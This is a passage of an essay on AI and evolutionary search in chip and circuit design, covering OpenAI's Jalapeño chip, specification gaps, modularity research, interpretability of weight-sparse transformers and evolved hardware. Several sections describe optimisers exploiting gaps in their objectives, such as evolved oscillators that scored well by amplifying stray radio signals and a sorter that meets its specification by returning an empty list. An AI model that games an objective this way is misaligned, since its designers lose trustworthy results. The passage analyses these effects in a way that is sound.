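OpenAI has gone further than Verkor and Architect Labs in that its chip physically exists. Jalapeño, which it developed with the chipmaker Broadcom, runs trained language models. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that AI helped the team get from the initial design to tapeout (sending the chip for manufacture) in nine months. People remained responsible for the architecture.

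The models mostly rewrote smaller circuits within a larger chip design. In *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models*, OpenAI estimates that these changes reduced the area of the basic circuit elements by about 13 per cent in a major unit that handles lists of numbers and by 10 per cent in another that multiplies matrices. One redesigned multiplier took up 15 per cent less area and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. These are the company's own figures. At a conference in August 2026, it had given a reduction of 8 per cent for what appears to be the first unit.

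A change like this is easier to check than a new design because the old circuit already fixes the correct output for every input. For example, suppose a circuit should turn on when a and b are both on, or when a and c are both on. Built that way, it needs three logic gates. A circuit that turns on when a is on and at least one of b and c is on needs only two. The two circuits agree on all eight combinations of a, b and c. Larger circuits have too many combinations to list, so engineers use software that compares the old and new circuits logically. In work for the chipmaker AMD, OpenAI's model used commercial tools to verify that each rewritten block still behaved like the original.

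An engineer can therefore accept a smaller multiplier without understanding how the model found it, or even why it works. Flint's requirement that people understand a complex machine before trusting it seems too strong here, if they can trust the checking software and the original circuit. The Jalapeño changes may not have been especially mysterious. OpenAI's president says he doubts that any of them were beyond human designers, according to Briefly's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations*.

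In an interview for Tom's Hardware's *‘This is how AI should be used’*, Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's hardware work, said the team used the industry's standard tools for the final checks and that "there's no real alternative today." These tools test, for example, whether every signal arrives on time and whether neighbouring wires interfere with one another.

In OpenAI's tests on finished chips, Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as competing systems at peak output, based on the chips' rated power. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that runs a public benchmark, also tested the chip, with OpenAI's engineers in the lab. These results compare whole systems with different memory and architectures, so they don't show how much the AI-written circuits contributed. Verification also didn't make the first version as efficient as it could be, since a revised version reportedly does up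 to 25 per cent more work per watt. Tom's Hardware could not tell whether people or AI had missed the improvement.

| Design | Who set the requirements? | Main check | What exists? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verkor's processor | People, using an existing instruction set | Comparison with Spike | Simulation, with an FPGA version planned |
| Redwood | Two human architects | The company's own AI verification | FPGA version |
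| Frostbite | AI agents, after people chose the programs | A specification that Lean can check, and simulation | Simulation |
| Jalapeño | People, with changes during the design | Standard industry tools, then measurement | Manufactured chips |

The requirements for Jalapeño were incomplete at the start. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that the team refined the specification as it measured and tested designs, and made major changes until the day it froze the circuit description. Engineers can still use component specifications when working this way, because they can write them during design as well as before it. But a team that can change both the design and the requirements has to make sure it doesn't relax a requirement merely because the design fails it.

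### A correct proof of the wrong thing

A proof can show that a design meets its specification, but not that the specification includes everything people need. Suppose someone asks for a program f that sorts lists, and writes this requirement:

for every list L, f(L) is in ascending order.

A program that always returns an empty list satisfies the requirement that its output f(L) be in order, because an empty list contains nothing out of order. A proof checker would rightly accept a proof that the program meets this requirement. The requirement also has to state that f(L) contains the same items as the input list L, each the same number of times. A program that meets both conditions will sort correctly, but it might take a century because neither condition limits its running time.

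Verkor ran into a milder version of this problem. When its engineers left out the limit on clock cycles per instruction, the agent sometimes produced a processor that was correct but much slower at certain tasks. When they included the limit, the agent added a cycle counter to its tests to confirm that the design met it.

An OpenAI experiment offers similar evidence. OpenAI gave five models the circuit descriptions of two small open-source processors and asked for faster versions. Separately, it gave them written requirements for the same processors and asked for new designs. Designs scored zero if they failed a correctness check or took up more than 16 times the original area. At the same computing budget, every model scored higher on both processors when working from the written requirements. OpenAI suggests that part of the improvement may have come from leaving out features that the requirements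 didn't list, such as extra instructions and counters for measuring performance.

In the Tom's Hardware interview *AI is starting to out-design chip engineers in narrow areas*, the chip-design researcher Igor Markov warns about asking a model for the "best" chip without a formal, unambiguous definition of "best". He says the model will produce something, and the engineers will "play whack-a-mole" with its faults.

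Having AI write the specification also risks putting the same mistake in the specification, the circuit and the tests. For example, if a model wrongly treats a temperature as a number that can't be negative, a 32-bit circuit would read −5 degrees as 4,294,967,291. With the same mistake in all three, the circuit would still pass its tests, and a proof that it meets the specification would succeed. Verkor had some protection against this because people had written the RISC-V standard and Spike independently of its agent. Frostbite's instruction set is new, so no comparable outside reference exists, although the company can compare the results of whole programs with those from ordinary computers.

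These problems change the job of human designers. In *Architecture 2.0*, a draft book on computer architecture, Janapa Reddi expects architects to spend more of their time deciding what a design is for, what evidence to demand and when to reject the design.

### Choosing a boundary, and what crosses it

Engineers can rely less on complete specifications by choosing parts whose mistakes do little harm. A processor's cache is a small, fast memory that holds copies of recently used data, and a replacement policy decides which copy to discard when the cache is full. Discarding the wrong copy slows the program but doesn't change its results, because the processor can fetch the data again.

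Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley used an AI system called ArchAgent to search for better replacement policies. In two days it found one that beat the previous best by 5.3 per cent on Google programs running on several processor cores. On a heavily studied set of standard single-core tests, it took 18 days to gain another 0.9 per cent. Sagar Karandikar, one of the researchers, told Tom's Hardware that people still provided a lot of guidance.

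But even a cache can affect more than speed. In 2018 security researchers disclosed Spectre, a group of attacks on processors that met the requirements of their instruction sets. These processors predict which instructions they will need and execute them early. If the prediction is wrong, they discard the results, but traces remain in the cache. An attacker can work out secret data that the discarded instructions used by timing later memory requests. The instruction set defines the correct results but not how long each request should take, so comparing results alone would not reveal the leak.

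An interface can also depend on assumptions about the neighbouring part. Verkor's requirements let the agent assume that incoming signals would be ready 70 per cent of the way through each clock cycle. At the speed of the finished design, that leaves the processor about 0.2 billionths of a second to use them. If a supplier's memory delivers signals after the 70 per cent point, the processor may give wrong answers even though it meets its own specification. Heat and electrical noise can also cross an interface, even if nobody listed them as inputs.

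A similar problem would arise if the van's monitor ran on the same computer as the learned controller. Suppose the controller uses so much computing time that the command to brake goes out half a second late. At 15.2 metres per second, the van travels another 7.6 metres before the backup acts. It had only 2.7 metres to spare, so it hits the obstacle at about 28 km/h. Engineers can prevent this by giving the monitor its own computer, but they then have to check what the two computers still share, starting with the power supply.

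## Whether search produces separable parts that people can understand

The monitor on the van lets engineers use a learned controller without examining its inside. If they could identify parts of the controller with separate jobs, they could also check those parts and trace a fault to one of them. Flint expected search to produce such parts only rarely, whereas Simon thought evolution would favour them. Experiments on evolved and learned networks partly support both views, and the results depend largely on what the search rewards besides performance.

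### A number for modularity

Researchers can draw a circuit or a neural network as a set of nodes joined by links. The usual measure of its modularity, which the physicists Michelle Girvan and Mark Newman introduced, is

Q = Σ [l/L − (d/2L)²]

with one term for each module. Here l is the number of links inside the module, d is the total number of link ends at its nodes, and L is the number of links in the whole network. The fraction l/L is the share of all links that lie inside the module. The squared fraction is roughly the share that would lie there if the links joined nodes at random and each node kept the number it has.

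Take two triangles joined by a single link, which makes seven links in all. Each triangle has three links inside it. Its corners have two, two and three links, so d is 7, and

Q = 2 × [3/7 − (7/14)²] ≈ 0.36

Dividing the same network so that each group has two corners of one triangle and one corner of the other gives a lower Q, about −0.21. A network's modularity is the highest Q of any division. If three links join the triangles instead of one, Q falls to about 0.17.

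Even a random network usually has some division with a Q above zero, so a network's Q is hard to interpret without a comparison. Q also depends only on the links, so researchers have to check separately whether the clusters match the jobs the network does. A network could divide clearly into two clusters that each do half of one job and half of another.

### Goals that share subproblems

The biologists Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon, in *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs* (2005), evolved circuits made of simple logic gates. Each circuit had four inputs, X, Y, Z and W, and had to compute

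(X XOR Y) AND (Z XOR W)

where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. When this goal stayed the same, evolution found circuits that worked, but their wiring was tangled. Kashtan and Alon then switched the goal every 20 generations between this function and

(X XOR Y) OR (Z XOR W)

The evolved circuits had one module for X XOR Y, another for Z XOR W, and a third that combined the two answers. Each time the goal switched, only the third module had to change, so the population adapted quickly. *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (Clune, Mouret and Lipson, 2013) compared fixed and switching goals on pattern-recognition networks. A fixed goal gave a median modularity score (Q) of 0.18, while switching at the most effective rate gave roughly 0.4.

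*An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) reports that when the goal is fixed, tangled solutions outnumber modular ones and usually score slightly better. An invented example shows how changing conditions can eliminate tangled solutions. Suppose a network's output should equal an input p, and the network computes it as a × p + b × q, where q is an input for a different job. If p and q are always equal, any a and b that add up to 1 work. If q sometimes equals −p instead, a − b must also equal 1. Only a = 1 and b = 0 meets both conditions, so the network has to ignore q.

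This method depends on the goals sharing subproblems and changing often enough for easy rewiring to be an advantage. Those conditions may not be very common in nature. Bacteria from changing environments tend to have more modular metabolisms than bacteria from stable ones, but insects also have modular gene networks for laying out body segments, a job that hardly changes. How designs vary may also matter. In *Mutation-rules and the evolution of Modularity* (2013), mutations that multiplied the strength of a connection by a random number led to modules when the goal was modular, with particular groups of inputs affecting particular groups of outputs.

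To use switching goals, an engineer must choose goals that recombine the right subproblems. That requires already knowing how the job divides into subproblems, which is a large part of what a specification would have recorded.

### A charge for connections

Clune and colleagues tried a selection pressure that needs no such knowledge. Their networks took eight pixels as input. The left and right halves of the image could each contain a pattern that counted as an object, and the network had to decide whether both did. Its performance was the share of the 256 possible images that it classified correctly.

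In 50 runs, the algorithm selected networks only for performance. In another 50, it also penalized each network by the sum of its connections' squared lengths, so a connection three times as long added nine times as much to the penalty. The algorithm applied this penalty only a quarter of the time, to keep performance more important. Each run lasted 25,000 generations of 1,000 networks.

| Result | Performance only | Performance and connection cost |
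|---|---|---|
| Median Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Median share of images answered correctly | 98% | 100% |
| Runs with left and right inputs in separate modules | None | 56% |
| Median generations to adapt when "both" became "either" | 65 | 3 |
| Median generations to adapt when "either" became "both" | 222.5 | 12 |

For the adaptation tests, the team collected 50 perfect networks of each kind and then changed the goal. Collecting 50 that could answer "both" took 110 runs with the cost and 320 without it.

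The team also looked for the best network at each combination of wiring cost and modularity, and found networks that performed perfectly throughout the range. Selection for performance alone therefore doesn't push a population toward modularity. But among the perfect networks, those with the lowest wiring cost were highly modular. A link between the part that examines the left half and the part that examines the right half adds to the wiring cost without helping either part.

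The result did not depend on the layout of the eye. When the researchers shuffled the positions of the inputs, the penalty still gave a median Q of 0.35, and penalising the number of connections worked about as well as penalising their length. Mutations that removed connections ten times as often as they added them did not produce modules. Another group later optimised the architecture of computer chips and found that penalising connections led to modularity there too.

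But the wiring penalty also raised Q on a job that doesn't divide, which was to report whether any four of the eight pixels were on. The increase was smaller than on the job with two halves. Clusters can therefore form because wiring is penalised, and an engineer who finds two clusters in an evolved controller can't assume that they do two jobs. Even on the job with two halves, 44 per cent of the runs with the penalty failed to separate the left inputs from the right ones.

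The kind of penalty also matters. Programs that train neural networks often penalise large weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection, by adding up their squares. In the example with p and q, if the two inputs are always equal, a² + b² is smallest when a and b are both one half, which mixes the inputs evenly. A penalty for each connection would favour a network that uses only one input, but it could be the wrong one, because a = 0 and b = 1 gives the same penalty as a = 1 and b = 0.

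### Clusters in trained networks

In a typical neural network, every neuron in one layer connects to every neuron in the next, and training only adjusts the weights of these connections. The strong connections may still form clusters. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) describes a test on networks that were trained to classify pictures and then had their weakest connections removed. The researchers shuffled the weights within each layer 320 times and measured how easily each version could be divided into clusters. If training arranges the weights into modules, the original should divide more easily than its shuffled copies.

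All the networks trained on pictures of clothing divided more easily than every one of their copies. So did two thirds of those trained on handwritten digits, but only one in ten of those trained on small colour photographs. Half of the networks trained on photographs divided less easily than every one of their copies. The paper describes the trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". A larger study, *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), found that training typically makes networks easier to divide than before, and often easier to divide than random networks with the same weights. *Clustering units in neural networks* (2022) applied Q to how similar neurons are in their function, since neurons can work together without strong direct connections.

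More recently, researchers have tried to make modules form during training. In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025), a network had to learn four unrelated functions at once while random noise disturbed its neurons. The wiring split into separate groups when a neuron's noise grew with its activity, as it does in the brain, but stayed mixed when the noise had a fixed size. A neuron that carries two signals is presumably more active, so it adds more noise to both. However, the task was designed to consist of four separate jobs.

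Imposing preset modules on a network has worked less well. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) reports that a penalty pushing weights into preset groups made a network less accurate, and the groups did not take on meaningful roles. Parnas had a similar complaint about programmers who divided a program into tidy modules with the boundaries in the wrong places. The paper instead makes modules compete. One part of the objective concentrates each picture on a few modules, while another encourages the network to use different modules for different pictures. Some modules then came to respond to categories such as dogs or vehicles.

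### Parts spread across many neurons

These tests may miss some modules because they treat the neuron as the smallest unit. Suppose one neuron outputs s + t and another outputs s − t, where s and t are two signals. Each neuron carries both signals, so removing either neuron damages both signals. But the sum of the outputs depends only on s and the difference only on t, so someone who knew this could remove one signal without affecting the other.

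In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) looked for such combinations in networks that had learned 11 simple tasks. One task was to respond in the direction opposite to a signal, and another was to report which of two signals was stronger. The researchers wanted to find one part whose removal harmed only the first task, and another whose removal harmed only the second. They tried dividing the network by neuron, then by a rotation of the neurons' combined activity (as in the example with s and t), and finally by a more flexible linear map. Their score rises when removing a part damages the intended task and falls when it damages the other.

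| How they divided the network | Score, softplus neurons | Score, tanh neurons |
|---|---|---|
| By neuron | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| By rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| By a general linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

Softplus and tanh are formulas that turn a neuron's input into its output. Earlier researchers had found no modules in the tanh networks, and a search for a better way to assign neurons to the two tasks raised the score only to 0.08.

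Saha and colleagues also separated content from style in image models, and grammar from meaning in language models. In one image model, a picture's closest matches were about 16 times as likely to share its style when the researchers compared pictures by the style part as by the content part. When they divided the model by neuron instead, the ratio was about 1. The evidence from these larger models, though, comes from finding similar pictures and sentences. The team hasn't yet removed the content part to test whether the model stops recognising objects but can still judge textures.

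This work makes it harder to maintain Flint's claim that most designs found by search have no simple parts, since parts can exist that nobody would see in a wiring diagram. But the researchers had to choose each pair of functions before they could separate them, and an engineer who fears an unwanted function in a controller may not know which function to look for.

### Studying a processor as if it were a brain

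Researchers can test how well people recover a design from a finished object by starting with an object whose design they know. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Other people had photographed the chip under a microscope and built a simulator from the images that tracks all 3,510 transistors. Jonas and Kording used the simulator to start three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and recorded everything.

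They first disabled the transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of brain damage. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. The remaining 385 affected only one or two of the games. These transistors belong to general-purpose circuits, such as those that add numbers, but a careless researcher might have concluded that one of them was specific to Donkey Kong.

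Other methods gave equally misleading results. Some transistors switched at rates that closely followed the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although they had no direct role in setting it. An analysis of the wiring sorted the transistors into several types, but the chip has only one. A statistical test for influences between regions found some real ones but missed an obvious one. When Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of the whole chip to six patterns, they did recover its clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. None of these methods produced the textbook description of a processor, which fetches an instruction, decodes it, and sends numbers from its registers to a unit that does arithmetic.

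A small team designed the 6502 in named modules, so it had parts to find. If the same methods fail to find parts in a design produced by search, that is weak evidence that it has none. The experiment also supports Parnas's view that much of the value of modules is in the documents that describe them.

Jonas and Kording acknowledge that they used the methods naively and only on games that were starting up. They think disabling transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation, such as one kind of sum. Researchers can do this with neural networks, because they can give a network any input and change any number inside it. Jonas and Kording recommend that researchers test their methods on systems they already understand before trusting those methods on others.

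### Taking apart an evolved circuit

Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell studied the harder case, a design produced by search with no documentation. It was the evolved circuit that tells two tones apart without a clock. They first found which cells of the chip they could ignore by forcing individual cells to a constant output. They then drew the remaining cells as an ordinary logic diagram and found three connected sections with loops in them.

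The input was a series of pulses, which lasted 500 microseconds for the low tone and 50 for the high one. The diagram suggested that the first two sections of the circuit should stop changing within 20 billionths of a second of the start of a pulse and stay that way until it ended. Yet within 200 billionths of a second of the end, the circuit's output correctly showed how long the pulse had been, and the diagram did not explain how the circuit had timed it.

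Thompson and Layzell found this hard to believe, so they checked it in several ways. The chip's power consumption fell to its resting level during a pulse. They connected internal signals to the outside one at a time and saw no activity, although doing this sometimes stopped the circuit from working. They built a small detector for pulses too short to observe directly, and it detected none. A simulation of the circuit failed to distinguish the tones, as did a copy they built from separate chips.

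Thompson and Layzell had a record of the circuit's ancestors, a kind of evidence that people who study human designs normally lack. The first ancestor to respond to the tones oscillated after each pulse, at one of two rates that depended on the pulse's length. Thompson and Layzell saw similar oscillations in the first section of the final circuit, and worked out in detail how the other two sections turn them into a steady output. They never established what starts the oscillation at the right rate, but guessed that charge slowly builds up or drains away somewhere in the chip during the pulse.

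The analysis was still useful to an engineer. A circuit with loops can work well for a long time and then change its behaviour permanently, and a search that tests each candidate for a few seconds cannot detect this. Thompson and Layzell showed that every pulse returns the whole circuit to the same logical state, which makes such a change very unlikely. They reached this conclusion without knowing how the circuit measures time.

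### Language models with few connections

A neural network is easier to analyse than Thompson's chip in one respect, because its behaviour depends only on numbers that researchers can read. But there are many of these numbers, and many of them affect any one answer. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI reduced the number of connections, much as Clune's connection cost did. They trained small language models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

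The team then gave the models 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, and looked for the smallest set of components that could do each task. These sets, which they call circuits, had about one sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has only 12 components and 9 connections. Near the start of the network, one component detects a quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later layer finds the position where the first component was active and copies the second component's value from there. The models could still do the tasks when the researchers froze everything outside their circuits at its average value, but performance fell sharply when they froze only the circuits.

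Another circuit determines whether a list of items needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, then checks whether the average exceeds a threshold. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the threshold is 0.15. Two opening brackets among 10 pieces of text give an average of 0.2, and the model correctly closes both. In a longer list, the same two brackets among 40 pieces give an average of 0.05, and the model closes only one.

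Gao and colleagues predicted this kind of mistake from the circuit, then found that the whole model made it on long lists. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. Predicting an unknown failure is much better evidence of understanding than fitting known answers, and it comes close to what Flint asked for.

In a later study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), researchers could explain a substantial fraction of the surviving weights one at a time. The same was not true of an ordinary model used for comparison.

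Sparse models of this kind need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary ones of the same ability. Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the most capable models, and they had trouble keeping models readable beyond a few tens of millions of nonzero weights. Each of the three circuits they studied closely took about a day of a researcher's time, and the team had picked those three because the circuits looked simple.

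Methods that work on ordinary models explain less. According to Gao and colleagues, one such method produces circuits with thousands of components and hundreds of thousands of connections. Researchers have used another to trace behaviour in commercial models, but it doesn't fully explain how those models select which earlier words to use. People can reverse-engineer small pieces of a large language model and repair some faults, as Transluce did with the comparison of 9.9 and 9.11, but nobody can yet explain a whole model.

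### Finding a part and ruling out its other effects

An engineer who wants to rely on a part needs to know what it does and that it does nothing else important. The second is much harder to establish. In the quotation-mark circuit, the four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses 9 of them. The experiments show that the circuit is enough to close quoted text, but not what the other 32 connections do. When the researchers checked the components on the rest of the training text, some kept a single meaning and others did not. In the bracket circuit, the six main channels have 283 connections, and components that the team left out of its description have another 1,217.

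Removing parts one at a time can also hide what they do. Suppose two different parts of a car's controller can each trigger emergency braking. Removing either one makes no difference, so a researcher might conclude that neither is involved, even though removing both would disable it. The overlap that Edelman and Gally admired in organisms therefore makes a design harder to understand. Saha and colleagues found a related problem when they separated the parts of a network used for two tasks. The rest of the network could still contain information relevant to those tasks, apparently shared or duplicated.

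Gao and colleagues accept that freezing components at their average values is an imperfect test. A component may never take its average value in normal use. For example, a component that is always +1 or −1 can average 0, and the rest of the network's response to 0 may reveal little about its ordinary behaviour.

A missing connection gives firmer evidence than any of these experiments, because a weight of zero transmits nothing, whatever the input. If an engineer can list every route out of a part and show that none leads to the brakes, the part cannot affect the brakes through the network, even in untested situations. With 41 connections, a person can at least begin such a list, though each connection leads to components with connections of their own. In an ordinary network, almost every weight is nonzero, so nearly every part has some route to every output.

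Gao and colleagues suggest training a sparse model to imitate an existing one on a narrow but important kind of behaviour, such as deception. They tried a simple version of this by changing the sparse model's component for quotation marks and translating the change back to the original model, which became much more likely to choose the other kind of mark. The procedure worked less well on a second task. Even a very good copy would leave a gap in a safety argument, because the original may have connections that the copy lacks.

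## Dependence on conditions and requirements nobody wrote down

Thompson and Layzell never found out how their evolved circuit measures the length of a pulse, so they couldn't tell from its structure what it needs to keep working. A search can produce a design without anyone listing the conditions it needs, and engineers may discover those conditions only when one changes and the design fails.

### The tone circuit

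*An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes the experiment that produced the circuit. Thompson used an FPGA with 4,096 cells and let evolution configure a 10 by 10 corner of it. Each cell could perform a simple logical operation on signals from its four neighbours, and also pass those signals straight through. Eighteen bits configured each cell, so a string of 1,800 bits described a whole circuit. No string could damage the chip, so the program could try any of them.

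The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kilohertz tone from a 10 kilohertz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This is easy with a clock, because the circuit can count ticks, but Thompson provided no clock and no components outside the chip. A cell reacts in less than 5 billionths of a second, while one cycle of the lower tone lasts at least 200,000 times as long. Many people thought the task was impossible.

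To score a candidate, the program loaded it onto the real chip and played ten half-second tones, five of each, in random order. A separate circuit added up the output voltage during each tone. If i_t is the total for tone t, then

fitness = (1/10) × | k₁ Σ i_t (1 kHz tones) − k₂ Σ i_t (10 kHz tones) |

and higher is better. Thompson set the constants k₁ and k₂, which differ by less than 1 per cent, so that a circuit that merely copied its input would score zero. When he made them equal, small quirks in the measuring equipment gave these useless circuits a positive score, and evolution could not get past them. An earlier objective, which checked only whether the output was above or below a threshold, had failed too.

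Each generation had 50 circuits. The best one survived unchanged, and the program bred the other 49 from parents chosen by rank, flipping an average of 2.7 bits in each. At five seconds a test, 5,000 generations need about two weeks of testing.

| Generation | Output of the best circuit |
|---|---|
| 0 | Steady 5 volts for both tones |
| 220 | Roughly a copy of the input |
| 650 | Mostly high for 1 kHz, still a copy of the input for 10 kHz |
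| 1,400 | Mostly high for 1 kHz and mostly low for 10 kHz, with strange waveforms |
| 2,800 | Low for 1 kHz and high for 10 kHz, with rapid glitches at 10 kHz |
| 3,500 | Correct except for rare spikes |
| 4,100 | Correct, with no spikes |
| 5,000 | No visible change |

Thompson then tested which cells the circuit needed. A program picked cells at random, forced each one to a constant output, and left it constant if the score didn't fall. Some cells had effects too small for the program to detect, so Thompson checked them by watching an oscilloscope for several minutes at a time. He found that only 32 cells were necessary.

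A few of these cells had no wired path to the output. When Thompson held the output of one in the top left corner constant, the circuit occasionally produced unwanted pulses or responded slightly late. Doing the same to one in the bottom right corner badly damaged performance, although its output was not connected to anything. He suggested that such cells affect their neighbours through the power supply or through electromagnetic fields. Thompson and Layzell later found that the unconnected cells lie on or next to the paths of signals whose timing is critical, which fits either explanation.

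During evolution, the temperature of the chip's case stayed within 5 degrees of 31.2 °C, and the final circuit worked perfectly across that range. When Thompson heated the chip to 43 °C or cooled it to 23.5 °C, the circuit still separated the tones most of the time, but one of its two outputs was no longer steady. The circuit's only time reference is the electrical properties of its components, which change with temperature.

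Thompson also moved the best circuit to a different 10 by 10 patch of the same chip, where it lost about 7 per cent of its score. Another member of the final population came within 0.1 per cent of a perfect score on the new patch, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance there.

### How popular accounts changed the story

The experiment became well known through articles that make the circuit sound stranger and more fragile than it was. *Creatures from primordial silicon* (Davidson, New Scientist, 1997) reports 32 essential cells and "a further five" without connections, and says that the circuit stopped working when Thompson disconnected those five. *On the Origin of Circuits* (Damn Interesting, 2007) adds these numbers to get 37, and says that disabling any one of the five stopped the circuit from telling the tones apart. Thompson's paper gives 32 as the total,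 and most of the damage came from one cell.

Davidson also writes that the circuit works only over a range of 10 °C, but it worked perfectly over that range and somewhat less well just outside it. Damn Interesting says that the design was unreliable on other chips of the same type, which is consistent with later tests, but the 1996 paper reports only the move within one chip. A loss of 7 per cent that evolution can repair in 100 generations is much less serious than a circuit that fails whenever someone moves it, though it would still inconvenience a manufacturer, who would have to repeat the repair for every unit.

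### Radios instead of oscillators

Layzell built a board on which a computer could connect plug-in components in almost any way by setting about 1,500 switches. Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* describes his attempt to evolve a 25-kilohertz oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular wave, from ten transistors. Conventional oscillators keep time with a capacitor, and large capacitors are hard to fit on a chip, so Layzell wanted to do without one.

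Transistors connected at random are very unlikely to oscillate. When Layzell rewarded only oscillation, evolution had nothing to build on, so he decided to reward a strong output even if it was just noise. The score was

a + k (f_min / f_max)(f_target − |f_target − f|)

where a is the strength of the output, f is its average frequency over 20 readings, f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest readings, and k is a constant. If the frequency was 60 hertz or less, only a counted.

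Half of the 20 runs produced true oscillators within 1 per cent of the target frequency. Some other circuits scored well even though their output was weak and its frequency kept changing. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were picking up and amplifying radio waves from nearby computers. The readings covered only 2 milliseconds, and the radio signal could stay steady for that long. The metal tracks on the board served as an aerial. In many of the failed circuits, the output voltage rose when someone brought a hand close.

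The radios were therefore failed oscillators that scored higher on the objective than they should have. But the paper presents them as valuable because they are a rare case of a machine acquiring a sense that its designer hadn't provided.

Layzell's working circuits also depended on things an engineer would be unlikely to list among an oscillator's operating conditions. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones could change the frequency by as much as 30 per cent. In earlier experiments, some circuits worked only while an oscilloscope was attached, because they used it as a connection to 0 volts. Some oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. Reloading them from the computer started them again, with the iron on or off, but only if the computer set the switches in the original order.

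### The same problem on newer chips

The manufacturer of Thompson's chip discontinued it, and other makers kept secret how configuration bits control their chips, so experiments of this kind largely stopped. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter resumed them in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware* (2021), using an inexpensive chip whose configuration format other people had worked out.

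Whitley and colleagues first built an oscillator by hand, using a long chain of cells, and loaded it onto four chips of the same model. Its frequency ranged from 9.365 to 9.912 megahertz across the chips, a spread of about 6 per cent. Then they evolved an oscillator on one chip and copied it to three others. Two of the copies produced no output, and the third ran at about 30 kilohertz, far from the frequency of the original. When they heated the original chip to 62 °C, the frequency rose by several orders of magnitude before the output fell to zero. After they refrigerated it to 7 °C, the circuit produced its normal output only once it had almost warmed up again.

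The hand-built oscillator also relies on the exact speed of its components, so this reliance isn't peculiar to search. But anyone who builds a ring of cells knows that its frequency depends on their speed, and can allow for variation in that speed. The evolved oscillator's makers had to discover the dependence by testing it. They had not yet reproduced the tone circuit, and they tested one evolved oscillator on three extra chips, so the experiment gives little idea of how common such failures are.

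### What search does with things the objective omits

These cases have a common explanation. Let S(x, c) be the score of design x under conditions c, such as a particular chip at a particular temperature. If every test takes place under the same conditions c₀, the search looks for the x with the highest S(x, c₀). It therefore treats two designs that score equally at c₀ as equally good, even if one of them would fail on another chip or at another temperature.

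Anything in the surroundings that raises the score can become part of the design. The soldering iron and the oscilloscope were available in every test, just as the transistors were, and the program had no information about which would come with the product.

Search can also remove a useful property because it worsens the score. The brake pedal arm's score is its mass in grams plus a penalty for bending, and lower is better. Suppose that candidates may have a rustproof coating, which adds 2 grams to each steel cell. On an arm with 14 steel cells, the coating adds 28 points. The simulation contains no rain, so the coating does nothing to offset those points, and selection will favour bare steel. An engineer could later correctly describe the arm as well optimised and still not expect it to rust.

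Some properties don't affect the score, so they are left to chance. In Thompson's experiment, the output was high for the lower tone at generation 1,400 but low for it at generation 2,800. His formula measures only the size of the difference between the two outputs, so either arrangement could score well. If the circuit had controlled a valve, the reversal would have mattered a great deal.

Conventional digital designers avoid much of this by leaving a margin. Suppose a signal takes 20 billionths of a second to pass through several gates, and the clock ticks every 40. Heat could then lengthen the delay by half, to 30 billionths, and the circuit would still give the right answer. Davidson gives the usual working range of microprocessors as −20 to 80 °C. The tone circuit has no such margin, because the delays help to produce its answer. A search that rewards speed would tend to remove the unused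 20 billionths of a second unless somebody included hot chips in the tests.

### The reality gap

Engineers who score candidates in a simulator prevent their designs from depending on nearby lab equipment, such as a soldering iron, but the designs then depend on the simulator. The reality gap is the difference between how a design behaves in simulation and how it behaves once built.

Sometimes a simulator permits designs that no factory can make. John Koza's group evolved many circuits in SPICE, a standard circuit simulator. Gordon and Bentley report in *On Evolvable Hardware* that the group couldn't build them because of features the simulator allowed, such as extremely high currents. A human designer would have rejected such currents immediately, but nobody had thought to include a limit in the program. The simulated temperature was also always 27 °C.

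A circuit that works in hardware can also fail in simulation. When Layzell's team simulated one of his evolved oscillators, including all the stray capacitance they expected in the real board, the simulated version didn't oscillate, so a search using that simulator would have rejected a working design.

In the smallest wavelength splitter that Bi and colleagues made in 2026, the crosstalk ratio for one colour was about 16 per cent in simulation and about 50 per cent in the finished device. The team's equations for light were accurate, but the manufactured device had a slightly different shape from the simulated one.

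Search doesn't account for all of that difference, because conventional splitters also come out of the factory slightly misshapen. Researchers could measure how much search adds by making conventional and searched devices of similar size in the same batch and comparing how far each falls short of its simulation. The searched devices would probably lose more if their performance depends on finer details. NASA's evolved antenna met its requirements in physical tests, so a large gap is not inevitable when the simulator is accurate and the shape is easy to make.

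### Learned models in place of physics

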